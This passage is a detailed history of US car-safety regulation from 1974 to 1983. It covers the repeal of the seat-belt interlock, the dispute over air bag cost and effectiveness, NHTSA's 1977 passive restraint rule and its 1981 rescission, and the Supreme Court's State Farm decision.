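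Congress settled on section 109 of the Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974. NHTSA had to change Standard 208 within 60 days of enactment, and the change had to take effect within 120. From then on, no federal standard could require a belt interlock or a continuous buzzer, or accept one as a means of compliance. The Act defined a continuous buzzer as one that sounds outside the first eight seconds after the driver turns the key.

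The final bill restricted passive restraints less than Wyman's amendment would have. NHTSA could still require them, but only after holding a public hearing and sending the rule to Congress. The House and Senate then had 60 days in session to reject it by a joint vote that did not need the president's signature. Once one such rule survived, later ones would be exempt from the procedure. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), the file of advice that went to the president, shows that the Justice Department considered this kind of congressional veto unconstitutional. The Transportation Department still recommended signing and called the passive restraint section "the most favorable compromise that was attainable". The National Transportation Safety Board disliked the section because it gave up a safety benefit, but thought the rest of the bill was worth having.

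President Gerald Ford approved the Act on October 27, 1974. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School Bus Safety Amendments*, issued the next day, he said the interlock had a laudable goal but was "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". He also urged everyone to wear seat belts.

The Act also barred dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment, but made an exception for interlocks and buzzers. A dealer could now disconnect the interlock in a new car if the buyer asked. Later that year Congress ended federal grants for states that passed belt-use laws.

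In place of the interlock, NHTSA required a light and a buzzer that each lasted four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no evidence for the choice, and the standard was still in force in 2004. NHTSA tested various reminders in 818 rental cars at Phoenix airport. Among drivers with the eight-second version, 13.1 percent left the terminal wearing both belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those with no reminder.

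In August 1974 the agency estimated that interlocks in every car would prevent 7,000 deaths a year. In December, after the repeal, it expected belt use to fall to 20 percent and estimated that belts with a short reminder would prevent 2,700. It had changed some other assumptions between the two estimates, so the difference of 4,300 deaths a year is only a rough measure of the repeal's effect.

### Why the interlock failed

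President Ford's explanation was coercion, which is partly right, but few drivers objected on principle. Westefeld and Phillips asked drivers who had disabled or evaded the device for their main reasons. Inconvenience and physical discomfort were the most common, each mentioned by 12 percent of all drivers interviewed, followed by short trips at 11 percent. Only 5 percent said they were opposed on principle, fewer than the 6 percent who wanted to warm up the engine, work on it or move the car in the driveway. In the 1974 cars, 46 percent of drivers found the shoulder strap uncomfortable. Of those who reported no discomfort, 72 percent wore both belts, compared with 7 percent of those with the most complaints. Every time they started the car, the interlock forced drivers to put on a belt that many of them found unpleasant.

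The 1975 model year makes it possible to test how much the starter lock itself mattered. After the repeal, carmakers briefly shipped cars with the lock disconnected but the light, buzzer and sequence check still working. These cars had the same belts and warnings as cars with interlocks. The only difference was that an unbelted driver could drive away with the buzzer sounding. In December 1975, Westefeld and Phillips asked owners which system their car had come with, whether they wore a belt and what had happened to the system.

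| System on delivery | Owners | Usually wore a belt | System disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous light and buzzer, with order check | 326 | 70% | 20% |
| Interlock | 818 | 50% | 36% |
| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 1,061 | 33% | 4% |
| None | 311 | 24% | not applicable |

Belt use was higher in cars with the continuous buzzer than in cars with the interlock, which kept unbelted drivers from starting the car. Owners of interlock cars were also more likely to disconnect the system, and most of those who did were left with no warning at all. The comparison is limited because owners were recalling what their car had come with, the systems were not randomly assigned, and the interlock cars were on average a month older. But among drivers whom observers had also seen on the road, belt use was still higher with the continuous buzzer, at 65 percent compared with 50 percent in interlock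 cars. Congress had outlawed both systems.

A later trial of a different design suggests that drivers mind some forms of compulsion less than others. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested an interlock that lets the engine start but locks the gearshift until the driver buckles up. About 80 percent of participants found it acceptable, according to The Day's *Seat Belt Interlocks Can Increase Restraint Use, IIHS Finds*, while only 32 percent favoured an ignition interlock. The two figures answer different questions, so the real gap is probably smaller. Federal law had already loosened by then. Since 2012, under the U.S. Code's section *Nonuse of Safety Belts*, a carmaker may use a belt interlock to meet a federal standard, but NHTSA still may not require one.

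Faulty switches gave people who disliked the interlock stories that could be told in Congress. About one driver in five reported a malfunction, and 9 percent had a car that would not start with the belt fastened. With millions of 1974 cars on the road, that meant hundreds of thousands of people. Half of the drivers with a fault had not had it corrected. But faults cannot explain most of the dislike, because 59 percent of drivers disliked the interlock and only 19 percent had ever had a fault, so at least 40 percent disliked one that had never had a fault. Makes with fewer faults did not consistently have higher belt use either. Chrysler owners reported the fewest faults and wore their belts the least, apparently because the belts jammed or were too short. Owners of foreign cars reported more faults than average and wore their belts the most, though most of those cars were small, and people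 in small cars wore belts more whatever the make.

Cost had little to do with the end of the interlock. In its August 1974 analysis, NHTSA assumed a price of $100 a car for the interlock system, less than half its figure for an air bag with a lap belt. The cost argument in the House was about air bags, so it better explains why the Act restricted passive restraints.

The Transportation Research Board blames the interlock's failure on a lack of proper field trials. NHTSA did run one trial, the rental car study, published in 1973, a year after the agency wrote the interlock into the rule. Drivers buckled up on 56 percent of trips in interlock cars and on 49 and 51 percent in cars with two kinds of buzzer, a difference that was not statistically significant. In every group, a third of drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car, and a third of owners of 1974 cars later had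 a disconnected one. The agency therefore had a good forecast of the trouble, but too late to use it easily. Only a longer trial in privately owned cars would have shown how fast belt use declined as the switches aged and drivers learned to get around them.

The interlock's lack of support best explains why the repeal was so fast and far-reaching. General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat had petitioned NHTSA to drop it before it went on sale, because they expected faults and angry customers. Ford had pressed for the device in 1971 and did not formally object, but it also worried about customers' reaction. The National Motor Vehicle Safety Advisory Committee, which advised the agency, also opposed it. NHTSA replied that the manufacturers' fears were speculative and that quality control was the manufacturers' job.

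In March 1974 NHTSA argued for passive restraints, partly on the grounds that the high belt use in interlock cars would fall as owners learned to disconnect the device. In June all four American carmakers told NHTSA that the interlock had tripled belt use, so passive restraints were unnecessary. By early September the heads of General Motors and Ford were publicly asking for the interlock's removal. Everybody with influence over Standard 208 wanted to replace the interlock, but they disagreed about what should replace it. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA at the time, later said he thought the interlock had saved lives.

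## Optional air bags and the dispute over their cost, 1974–1977

With the interlock gone, NHTSA still wanted to require passive restraints, and had proposed a new version of the rule in March 1974. The carmakers wanted to sell air bags as an option instead. That July, Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, told a conference of engineers that the device worked as intended. He wanted it to remain optional while the company reduced the air bag's weight and cost. General Motors had been selling air bags as an option for six months.

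### The air cushion option

General Motors called its product the air cushion restraint system. It had a bag in the steering wheel for the driver and a larger cushion in the instrument panel for the passengers. The passenger cushion filled more slowly in low-speed crashes. The first 1,000 cars with the system, from the 1973 model year, had no seat belts, but Allstate added belts to the ones it bought for its company fleet. The cars offered to the public had lap belts.

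The company had planned 100,000 of these cars for 1974 and a million for 1975. In June 1973 Cole suspended both plans because NHTSA had not yet settled on a test dummy. When the agency adopted a dummy that met the company's objections, he announced 50,000 cars for 1974 and 100,000 for 1975, all Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles. Sales began in January 1974, during the oil embargo, when buyers were turning away from large cars.

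General Motors sold 10,243 cars with air bags in three model years, although it had capacity for 100,000 a year. In May 1975 it told NHTSA that it had spent $60 million on the system, was losing $250 on each one sold, and had no plans to offer it after the 1976 model year. Albaum reports that by then all the potential suppliers of air bags had stopped production work. One of them, Allied Chemical, did not expect to make the equipment on a meaningful scale until a federal rule led carmakers to place large orders.

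Choosing an air cushion also let the buyer of a 1974 car avoid the ignition interlock, but very few people paid for one. Many drivers probably did not know they could avoid the interlock this way.

### Weak promotion or weak demand

In November 1976 the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Albert Karr described the resistance he had met when he tried to buy a car with air bags. The *Journal*'s survey of car buyers and dealers suggested that many dealers knew little about the device and often discouraged customers who asked about it. Cole, who had retired, told the *Journal* that a carmaker had to create a desire for such an option, and that General Motors had not done so. In 1979 the company's president, E. M. Estes, admitted on television that it "didn't really push" air cushions. The insurers' institute went further in *GM and the Airbag* (1980), accusing the company of a deliberate policy of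 discouraging consumer interest.

NHTSA hired a consulting firm, National Analysts, to examine the charge. The firm's report, *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983), drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. The consultants found no evidence that General Motors lacked commitment. They blamed uncommitted dealers and consumer doubts that the company's thin market research had missed. Two-thirds of the owners of large General Motors cars had expressed interest in air cushions, but the consultants argued that this did not mean they would have bought them.

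Both accounts find fault with the dealers, and they differ mainly on whether better selling would have been enough. In a telephone survey that General Motors commissioned in 1975, 68 percent of 475 buyers of full-size Oldsmobiles were at least somewhat aware of the option, 11 percent had considered it and 3 percent had bought it. Most of those who had heard of it never considered it, and price was a large part of the reason. Only 1 percent said they would have a great deal of interest in an air cushion at $300, compared with about 33 percent at $100.

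The few people who bought air bags were mostly pleased with them. In company surveys summarised in NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), 4 percent of owners of large cars with air bags would not have them in their next car even at no cost, compared with 20 percent of owners of large cars without them. Those owners had chosen air bags, so their approval is weak evidence of what other buyers would have thought. But some also complained that dealers had tried to talk them out of it.

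The sales figures are poor evidence about what the public would accept, because General Motors offered air bags as an expensive option on the kind of car that people had stopped buying, through dealers who did not want to sell them. The figures are more useful as evidence about leaving air bags to manufacturers' choice, since a company that loses money on each unit has little reason to promote it.

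### Two surveys, two answers

In May 1972, Chrysler became the first carmaker to publish a consumer survey on the subject. It showed 270 couples in Kansas City, Missouri, a set of 1971 Chryslers with different restraints and a demonstration of an air bag. It also gave them a list of pros and cons, with many cons for air bags and few for belts. Afterwards, 84 percent preferred seat belts and 3 percent preferred air bags.

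General Motors had asked much the same question a year earlier and got a very different answer. It brought 333 men and 297 women who had recently bought new cars to a research centre near Chicago. They inspected the restraints, watched films of air bags and automatic belts, and rated the choices before and after hearing the prices, which were $130 to $160 for an air bag and $25 to $30 for ordinary belts. Half still preferred the air bag once they knew the prices. A quarter chose automatic belts, a fifth chose ordinary belts and the rest wanted no restraint. The company did not publish the study, which became widely known in 1979, when Representative John Burton of California accused General Motors of suppressing it.

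The difference lay mostly in what people were told, since few had any experience of their own to draw on. A 1978 telephone survey for the group Consumer Alert shows the effect within a single interview. At first 47 percent of respondents favoured air bags over ordinary belts. Support fell to 41 percent when the interviewer mentioned a price of $200, to 25 percent after a $500 replacement cost, and to 14 percent by the end, after information on how well each device worked. General Motors' method was fairer than Chrysler's because it presented each restraint in the same way. It also showed participants in Chicago favourable, unfavourable and balanced news stories about air bags, and 56 percent still chose air bags over automatic belts, though none of them had to pay.

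### What an air bag would cost

The government and the carmakers never agreed on how much air bags for the whole front seat would add to the price of a car. The table gives the main estimates. The conversions to 1982 dollars use consumer price multipliers from NHTSA's 1984 analysis where it has them.

| Source and date | Estimate | In 1982 dollars | Assumed volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1971 survey | $130–160 | $319–392 | not stated |
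| General Motors, May 1975 | $218 | about $390 | all cars, under a mandate |
| John DeLorean, August 1975 | $111.50 | about $200 | not stated |
| Secretary Coleman, December 1976 | about $100 | about $170 | not stated |
| Transportation Department, June 1977 | $112 | $181 | all cars, under a mandate |
| General Motors, 1977 | $193 | $312 | all cars, under a mandate |
| Ford, 1977 | $235 | $380 | all cars, under a mandate |
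| Ford, July 1979 | $825 (in 1982 dollars) | $825 | 200,000 a year |
| General Motors, December 1983 | $1,116 | $1,070 | 250,000 a year |
| General Motors, December 1983 | $838 | $803 | 3 million a year |
| NHTSA, July 1984 | $320 (in 1982 dollars) | $320 | 1 million a year |

The lowest private estimate came from a study that DeLorean, a former General Motors vice president, ran for Allstate, which supported air bags. His figure includes profit for the manufacturer and the dealer. It appears in the *Background Manual on the Occupant Restraint Issue* (1978), a collection by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

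Air bags cost more per car at low volume because a carmaker has to spread its spending on engineering and tooling over fewer units, and its suppliers charge far more for short runs. When Ford asked for quotes on 11,000 systems a year, the passenger's module came to about $500, compared with its estimate of $179 at 200,000 a year. In 1984, Mercedes-Benz sold a driver's air bag in the United States, together with a device that tightened the passenger's belt in a crash, for $880, and expected to sell about 5,000 a year. NHTSA estimated that the air bag part of that system would add $220 to the price of a car at a million a year.

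The surveys that NHTSA reviewed found that most people were willing to pay between $150 and $350 for air bags, in 1982 dollars. A carmaker could perhaps meet that price if it made a million systems a year, but not if it made 5,000. As long as air bags were optional, it would not make a million until people were buying them.

Production volume explains less than half of the gap between the carmakers' estimates and the government's, though. In 1982 dollars, General Motors' figure for 250,000 cars a year was $750 higher than NHTSA's, and raising production to 3 million narrowed the gap by only about $270. Much of the rest came from disagreement about parts. Even at 3 million cars a year, General Motors priced the driver's module at $118 and the passengers' at $218, while NHTSA priced them at $39 and $85. Ford insisted on a microprocessor built to roughly military standards, while NHTSA assumed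 that an ordinary automotive one would do, which lowered the price by about $60.

The carmakers' estimates also rose steeply. After inflation, General Motors' figure for mass production was more than two and a half times as high in 1983 as in 1977. Meanwhile the electronics became cheaper. NHTSA's contractors found that Ford's diagnostic unit cost less than half as much in 1982 as in 1979. William Haddon, who by then ran the insurers' institute, told the Transportation Department in 1977 that the companies used cost arguments to try to defeat automatic protection. The carmakers' rising estimates fit his claim, but the government's own estimate rose by three-quarters in real terms between 1977 and 1984, so its early numbers were too low as well.

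NHTSA's 1984 figure is the best supported in the table. The agency's contractors took apart a Ford system and a Mercedes system, priced every component, and added standard margins for the manufacturer and the dealer. They arrived at $320 for the Ford design and $310 for the Mercedes design, which did not cover the middle seat. These are still estimates, because nobody was making a million air bags a year. A later price gives a rough check. In the 1988 model year General Motors offered a driver's air bag on one Oldsmobile for $350, or about $285 in 1982 dollars. In 1983 it had estimated the price at $625 in the same dollars, for 250,000 cars a year. The company may have sold the 1988 option below cost, as it had the air cushion, but the difference is large.

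### The jury study

The carmakers also doubted that air bags would save as many lives as NHTSA claimed. General Motors' main evidence was a June 1973 study in which a "jury" of four of its engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes from 1967 to 1972 and judged what different restraints would have done. They concluded that lap belts would have saved 17 percent of the people killed, if all had been wearing one, and lap-and-shoulder belts 31 percent. Air cushions alone would have saved 18 percent, and air cushions with lap belts 29 percent. The study helped persuade General Motors to put lap belts in its air cushion cars, and the company cited it to NHTSA in October 1973 as a reason to wait for more experience on the road.

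John Trees, an actuary at Allstate, attacked the study before a Senate committee. He said that nobody had shown that such a jury gave reliable answers, and that the sample was skewed. About half the cases came from crash investigations that the Transportation Department itself considered unrepresentative. The others came from Motors Insurance, a General Motors subsidiary that covered damage to the customer's own car but not liability to other people, so its files would contain too many single-car crashes, which are more severe than others. General Motors did not withdraw or amend the study.

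Trees was right about the sample, and its bias may have favoured belts, since single-car crashes include many rollovers, where an air bag does little. Yet the jury's figure for air bags has proved more accurate than the government's. It is close to the 14 percent reduction in driver deaths that NHTSA found in 2001, whereas in December 1975 the agency was assuming that air bags were 55 percent effective.

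But the jury's results did not support the company's conclusion, because they compared air cushions with belts that everybody wore. About a fifth of drivers wore belts at the time, so by the engineers' own figures belts would have saved about 6 percent of the victims, a third as many as air cushions. In 1977 General Motors produced a second comparison by engineers, which found that air cushions with lap belts protected people no better than belts did at their current rate of use. The Transportation Department rejected it as "a long series of qualitative judgments" by employees of an interested party.

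Crash data could have settled the argument. *1974 Accident Experience with Air Cushion Restraint Systems* describes the national network NHTSA set up to investigate crashes of air bag cars, but there were so few of these cars that there was little to investigate. By April 1976 air bags had inflated in 89 crashes, in which four people had died. One was an unrestrained infant lying on the front seat, and two were in cars whose passenger compartments had been destroyed. Charles Kahane of NHTSA calculated that four deaths were still more than the agency's 55 percent figure would predict. The agency did not release his analysis until several years later.

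### Coleman's demonstration

The idea of a large trial came from George Eads, an official of the White House council that reviewed regulations for their effect on inflation. In February 1975 he suggested that the government pay for air bags in 500,000 cars a year, so that the country would not be stuck with an expensive rule if NHTSA's assumptions proved wrong. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA, did not object to a trial but refused to suspend rulemaking for one. In April 1976, shortly before he left office, he recommended requiring passive restraints for drivers from the 1980 model year and for front passengers two years later. He called the shortage of field data the proposal's "Achilles heel" and expected a hostile reaction from the public and Congress, but thought the lives saved would justify the requirement.

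Secretary of Transportation William Coleman, a corporate lawyer and liberal Republican, announced his decision on December 6, 1976, a month after President Ford lost the election. He accepted nearly all of Gregory's case. He was convinced that air bags worked and that carmakers could produce them at a reasonable cost, and he estimated that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By the same estimate, belts already prevented 3,000 at their current rate of use, so the gain was about 9,000. That is just above the range of 4,410 to 8,960 in NHTSA's 1984 analysis.

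Even so, he declined to require them because he believed most Americans would not accept them. With the interlock in mind, he feared that public anger would lead Congress to strike down the rule. The department estimated that this would cost the industry $600 million, and he thought it would badly damage trust in safety regulation. His notice of the hearings had cited General Motors' poor sales as a sign of low public acceptance.

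The evidence for this fear was thin. People who are reluctant to pay extra for an unfamiliar option may not object to something that comes with every car. In a national survey by the insurers' institute, about 80 percent of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required nothing of them. Even a poll by the carmakers' trade association found drivers less likely to vote against a law requiring air bags than against one requiring them to wear belts. Albaum concludes that Gregory and Coleman both somewhat overestimated the resistance.

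Coleman's main aim for the trial was to let people see air bags work so that they would ask for them, with data collection secondary. He proposed that carmakers sell 500,000 cars with passive restraints over two years from September 1978, charging buyers no more than $100 for full front air bags and $50 for a driver's bag. The programme would cost $86 million, of which buyers would pay $36 million and the industry most of the rest.

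The companies signed on January 18, 1977, two days before the administration ended:

- **General Motors** agreed to have capacity for 300,000 air cushion cars, of which up to 50,000 could have only a driver's bag, and to spend at least $5 million promoting them.
- **Ford** agreed to build 140,000 cars with a driver's bag in the 1980 and 1981 model years, provided it could get product liability insurance.
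- **Volkswagen** agreed to make at least 125,000 cars with automatic belts between 1975 and 1980, a total that included cars it had already sold.
- **Mercedes-Benz** agreed to 2,250 cars with a driver's bag.

Three insurers offered or confirmed a 30 percent discount on some injury premiums for cars with full front air bags. On paper, the plan was a much better test than the air cushion option. It promised about forty times as many air bag cars. It also capped the price and committed the two biggest automakers to advertise, which addressed both reasons people gave for the option's failure.

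Cole no longer believed in that kind of test. In January 1977 he wrote to Haddon, "Another test will prove nothing." He now thought the only way to get passive restraints started was to make them mandatory, although he told the department a few months later that the industry would need six years.

The contracts also let the companies withdraw if the department proposed a new passive restraint rule. The manufacturers had insisted on this clause because they did not want to pay for a voluntary demonstration and then face a mandate as well. The demonstration could therefore survive only if the next administration left Standard 208 unchanged. Brock Adams, Coleman's successor, proposed a new rule in March 1977 and agreed with a reporter that the demonstration was "now out the window".

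## The 1977 rule, its repeal in 1981 and the State Farm case

Brock Adams accepted nearly all of Coleman's findings, but on June 30, 1977 he issued the passive restraint rule that Coleman had declined to make. Coleman had feared another public revolt like the one against the interlock, but Adams thought drivers had hated the interlock because it forced them to do something, which a passive restraint would not. Adams also had a new reason to hurry, since federal fuel economy standards were about to push Americans into smaller, lighter cars, in which people were more likely to die in a crash.

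### Adams's rule

Adams issued another performance standard. Carmakers could meet it with air bags, automatic belts or anything else that protected front-seat dummies in a frontal crash at 30 miles per hour. If the system worked only in frontal crashes, the carmaker also had to install lap belts. The side and rollover tests of 1971 became optional, and the rear seats needed no passive protection.

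The requirement was to take effect in three stages, based on wheelbase, the distance between a car's front and rear axles. Cars with a wheelbase over 114 inches were to comply from September 1, 1981, those over 100 inches from September 1, 1982, and all others from September 1, 1983. Adams expected the stages to cover about 2.5 million, 5 million and 2.5 million cars a year, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

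The 1966 Act gave carmakers at most a year to meet a new standard, unless the Secretary found good cause for a longer wait. Adams allowed four years before the first stage. General Motors said it needed that long, the makers of the chemical that inflates air bags had to expand production about tenfold, and Adams hoped that early sales would get buyers used to passive restraints. There was probably a political reason too. Joan Claybrook, the former Nader associate whom President Carter had put in charge of NHTSA, wanted to start in September 1980. She told Albaum that Adams's staff worried about starting the phase-in while he was running for the Senate.

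Adams started with large cars for engineering reasons. A large car has more room in the dashboard, and its longer front end gives the bag more time to inflate. A small car might need a new instrument panel, glove compartment and air conditioner. Many people thought this sequence was backwards because small cars were more dangerous, and it made sense only if Americans kept buying large cars.

Adams also had to justify the rule without much evidence from the road. Only about 12,000 cars had air bags. Based on similar cars without them, his department expected 91 injuries of at least moderate severity and found 38, which is 58 percent fewer. Albaum notes that the result was not statistically significant. Adams argued that it did not have to be. He read the history of the 1966 Act and the Sixth Circuit's 1972 ruling to mean that the government need not wait for wide use of a technology before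 requiring it. Otherwise the rule could never have begun, because carmakers had shown that they would not put enough air bags on the road voluntarily. The department relied mainly on more than 2,000 crash tests conducted since 1969.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected to this two years later in *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979). The sceptics were right to question the department's estimates, since air bags later proved much less protective than it had assumed.

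### Challenges from both sides

Under the 1974 law, Congress could still reject the rule by a vote of both houses. Representative E. G. Shuster of Pennsylvania introduced a resolution to do so seven minutes after Adams finished his press conference, and Senator Robert Griffin of Michigan soon introduced another. Insurers, doctors, consumer groups and the United Automobile Workers lobbied for the rule, and the American Automobile Association, which had opposed passive restraints, changed sides. On October 12 a House committee narrowly voted to shelve Shuster's resolution, which had 162 co-sponsors, and the Senate defeated Griffin's, 65 to 31.

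The rule then faced court challenges from opposite directions. Nader wrote in *Politics Delayed Car Safety* that long-time air bag supporters were understandably relieved, but he wanted the protection sooner and sued over the four-year wait and the phase-in. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, wanted no rule at all. It argued that the evidence for air bags was too weak and that Adams had ignored public opinion.

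The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both challenges in February 1979, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*. In rejecting Nader's challenge, the judges held that an agency forcing new technology must consider whether producers can supply it and whether the public understands the need for it, and that both considerations were good cause for delay. They found no proof that politics had set the dates. Claybrook's account of the Senate race came out in an interview years later.

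The court rejected the foundation's challenge to the evidence for air bags. More people had died in air bag cars than the agency had estimated, but the judges thought that about 200 crashes were too few to support a conclusion. They added that an agency relying on laboratory tests must watch what happens on the road and change the rule if necessary.

Adams had declared that the law did not tell him to consider public acceptance. The judges agreed with the foundation that it did. The Act required standards to be "practicable", and they could not see how a device like the interlock, which annoyed drivers so much that they disconnected it, could be practicable. They upheld the rule anyway, because Adams had explained why he expected little resistance. He had evidence for this, since about 80 percent of the automatic belts already on the road were in use.

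### How a belt could satisfy the rule and hang unused

The rule's most dangerous weakness concerned automatic belts. The crash test measured what happened to a dummy with the restraint in place, so it could not show whether drivers would leave the belts in place.

When NHTSA first wrote automatic belts into the rule in 1971, it required an emergency release that did not separate the belt. Justice Byron White's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) describes what followed. In April 1974, at a carmaker's suggestion, the agency accepted an ordinary buckle as the release, which let an occupant detach the belt. Cars with this buckle also had to have an ignition interlock and a warning buzzer to make people reattach the belt. Six months later Congress banned both devices, and the agency removed them from the provision but kept the buckle.

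Hardly anyone objected to this in 1977, because few people expected many cars to have automatic belts. The belt ran from the door to the floor between the seats, so it suited cars with two separate front seats. Most American cars had a front bench, and nobody had designed an automatic belt for a middle passenger. The department expected air bags in 62 percent of new cars. But Nader warned Adams at the hearings that April that the companies might collude to meet the standard with automatic belts.

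At first the companies promised both air bags and automatic belts, but they cut back their air bag plans year by year. General Motors had planned to offer air bags on all its full-size cars by the 1981 model year, and Ford on at least one large car. Allied Chemical stopped making air bags in December 1978 because it had concluded that most cars would have automatic belts. In September 1979 General Motors said that new tests showed risks to children close to the dashboard, and withdrew the option for 1980 models. Within weeks it reported that the problem was under control, but in June 1980 it cancelled its 1982 air bags to save about $20 million. Ford ended its programme in February 1981. It blamed rising costs and the collapse of the large-car market, and said that its first delays had come from concern about children.

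Claybrook tried to rescue the air bag in Congress. She worked with Senator John Warner of Virginia on a compromise that would have delayed the standard by a year, applied it to small cars first, and required the largest companies to offer air bags on at least one line of cars. The Senate passed it in September 1980. The House narrowly rejected it in October and again, by three votes, in December. A last attempt failed when Nader refused to help because the bill also weakened the bumper standard.

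Meanwhile the cars themselves were changing. The Iranian revolution of 1979 sent fuel prices up and buyers toward small cars with separate front seats, exactly the kind that suited an automatic belt. By April 1981 the department's forecasts had changed completely:

| Forecast | In 1977 | In April 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| New cars with air bags | 62% | 1% |
| Use of automatic belts | 60% | 15–60% |
| Lives saved each year | 9,000 | 750–7,500 |

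If the upper ends of the 1981 ranges correspond, as they presumably do, replacing nearly all the air bags with belts would have reduced the 9,000 lives saved by only about 1,500, provided that 60 percent of people kept the belts fastened. Nearly all the rest of the loss depended on how many people would unhook the belts, which the standard did not control.

### Delay and rescission

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, when the American car industry was losing money and 200,000 auto workers were unemployed. David Stockman, his budget director, had already listed the passive restraint rule among the rules to rescind quickly. In February the new Transportation Secretary, Drew Lewis, proposed delaying the first stage by a year. Lewis conceded in the notice that the delay would mean 600 more deaths and 4,300 more serious injuries. A few days later he told car dealers that he would have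 liked a four-year moratorium.

The department confirmed the one-year delay in April, after cutting its estimate of the extra deaths to between 75 and 490. It argued that the standard would lead to the loss of 100,000 large-car sales and 13,200 jobs. On the same day it proposed three options for the whole standard: start with small cars, require every car to comply in March 1983, or drop the requirement.

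The decision fell to Raymond Peck, a lawyer who had become head of NHTSA. He drafted it himself during a holiday in Colorado, away from his staff, and announced on October 23, 1981 that he was rescinding the rule. He argued from the companies' plans, under which about 99 percent of new cars would have automatic belts, most of them easy to detach. Once a driver had unhooked such a belt, putting it back took the same effort as buckling an ordinary one, and few people made that effort. The agency therefore could not predict that the standard, which would cost about $1 billion a year, would raise belt use much. Peck also feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against later safety measures.

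Peck's senior staff disagreed. Michael Finkelstein, who ran rulemaking, told him with some profanity that the decision was stupid. Peck said later that their whole case for the standard was that the country would never get air bags without it, and that he thought he could get them by other means. He persuaded Mercedes-Benz to sell them in the United States and worked out a plan with Ford for 5,000 government cars. But Mercedes had told NHTSA in 1980 that it planned to put air bags in all its 1982 American models, and it held back because of the uncertainty over the standard.

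Claybrook, by then at the consumer group Public Citizen, had pointed out the weakness in the argument before Peck adopted it. She told a House hearing in April that the agency was letting the companies decide the outcome. She said they could offer the worst possible system, the public would dislike it, and the agency would then say that the standard had no benefit.

### Nordhaus and the question of belt use

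William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had served on Carter's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated for the insurers that the one-year delay would cost the country about five times what it saved, a net loss of more than $200 million. He estimated that dropping the standard would lose about $4.5 billion. The best option he studied was to accept the delay for large cars but apply the standard to small cars a year early, in the 1983 model year. That August, with revised figures, he put the standard's net benefit at $2.5 billion.

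NHTSA took Nordhaus's work seriously and used much the same method. The main difference was the assumed rate of automatic belt use. Nordhaus assumed 60 percent, as the department had in 1977, while NHTSA now assumed anything from 15 to 60 percent. About 11 percent of drivers wore ordinary belts at the time, so the bottom of the agency's range meant that automatic belts would achieve almost nothing.

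His clients had an interest in the answer. But two other economists, Richard Arnould and Henry Grabowski, also favoured automatic belts in an unsponsored study, even if use rose only modestly above that of manual belts. They found air bags too expensive to yield any real net benefit.

The appeals court later put the break-even point at 13 percentage points of extra belt use. Added to the existing 11 percent, that comes to 24 percent, well inside NHTSA's range. The dispute was therefore about whether roughly one driver in four would leave an automatic belt connected.

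There was some evidence that automatic belts increased use. In Volkswagen Rabbits, NHTSA found 84 percent use with automatic belts and 34 percent with manual ones. In 1978 and 1979 Chevettes, the figures were 72 and 34 percent. The agency discounted both results because the cars had an ignition interlock, which the makers had added by choice, and because people who buy such cars are not typical. The second objection is fair, since even with manual belts, Rabbit owners buckled up about three times as often as drivers in general.

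The first is weaker, because General Motors left the interlock out of the 13,000 automatic-belt Chevettes it sold in 1980, and use was 70 percent, almost unchanged. Those buyers had still chosen the car, and Chevette owners liked the belts much less than Rabbit owners did. Only 41 percent said they would want an automatic system in their next car, compared with 84 percent of Rabbit owners. Nobody could tell from this how a reluctant public would behave. But use across the whole fleet would have had to drop to about a third of the Chevette rate to fall short of break-even.

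### State Farm

State Farm, the largest car insurer, and an association of smaller insurers challenged the rescission in the appeals court in Washington. Allstate had led the industry on air bags for a decade, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration. In June 1982 three judges ruled unanimously that the rescission was arbitrary. Judge Abner Mikva thought Congress had shown support for passive restraints several times since 1974, and that NHTSA therefore owed an especially convincing explanation. Carmakers and the government appealed, and the Supreme Court decided the case on June 24, 1983.

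The justices first had to settle how strictly to review a repeal. All nine rejected the carmakers' argument that withdrawing a rule is like never having issued one, a choice courts rarely disturb. The 1966 Act subjects orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard to the same review. An agency that revokes a rule is also reversing its own earlier judgment, so it has to explain why it changed its mind. The justices also rejected Mikva's stricter test, because resolutions that Congress never passed could not change the standard of review.

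The Court applied the test in the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Justice White wrote that an agency usually fails this test if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or gave one too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's or supply a better reason on its behalf.

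The Court was unanimous on air bags. Even if Peck was right that detachable belts were useless, that only justified no longer accepting them. It did not justify giving up on passive restraints, because the standard also allowed air bags, which NHTSA still said were effective. The agency could have required air bags alone, but its explanation never discussed that option.

In court, lawyers for the industry and the government offered reasons against an air bag mandate, such as the difficulty of fitting air bags in small cars. White replied that the agency itself had given no reasons. He also held that the agency could not rely on the industry's preference for belts. The carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the air bag and lost, he wrote, and a regulator could not drop a standard just because the companies had chosen a poor way to meet it.

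The Court split five to four on detachable automatic belts. White accepted that the agency could doubt the Rabbit and Chevette figures, and that real uncertainty can justify withdrawing a rule. But he said the agency had to explain the uncertainty, and that it had overlooked how an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until someone unhooks it, while a manual belt must be buckled on every trip. Surveys showed that 20 to 50 percent of motorists wore belts some of the time, and that most people who didn't had forgotten or found it a bother. Those people might leave an automatic belt connected out of habit and so stay protected.

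The argument is good, but a belt that someone has unhooked also stays unhooked. White did not claim to know which effect was larger, and he sent the question back to the agency.

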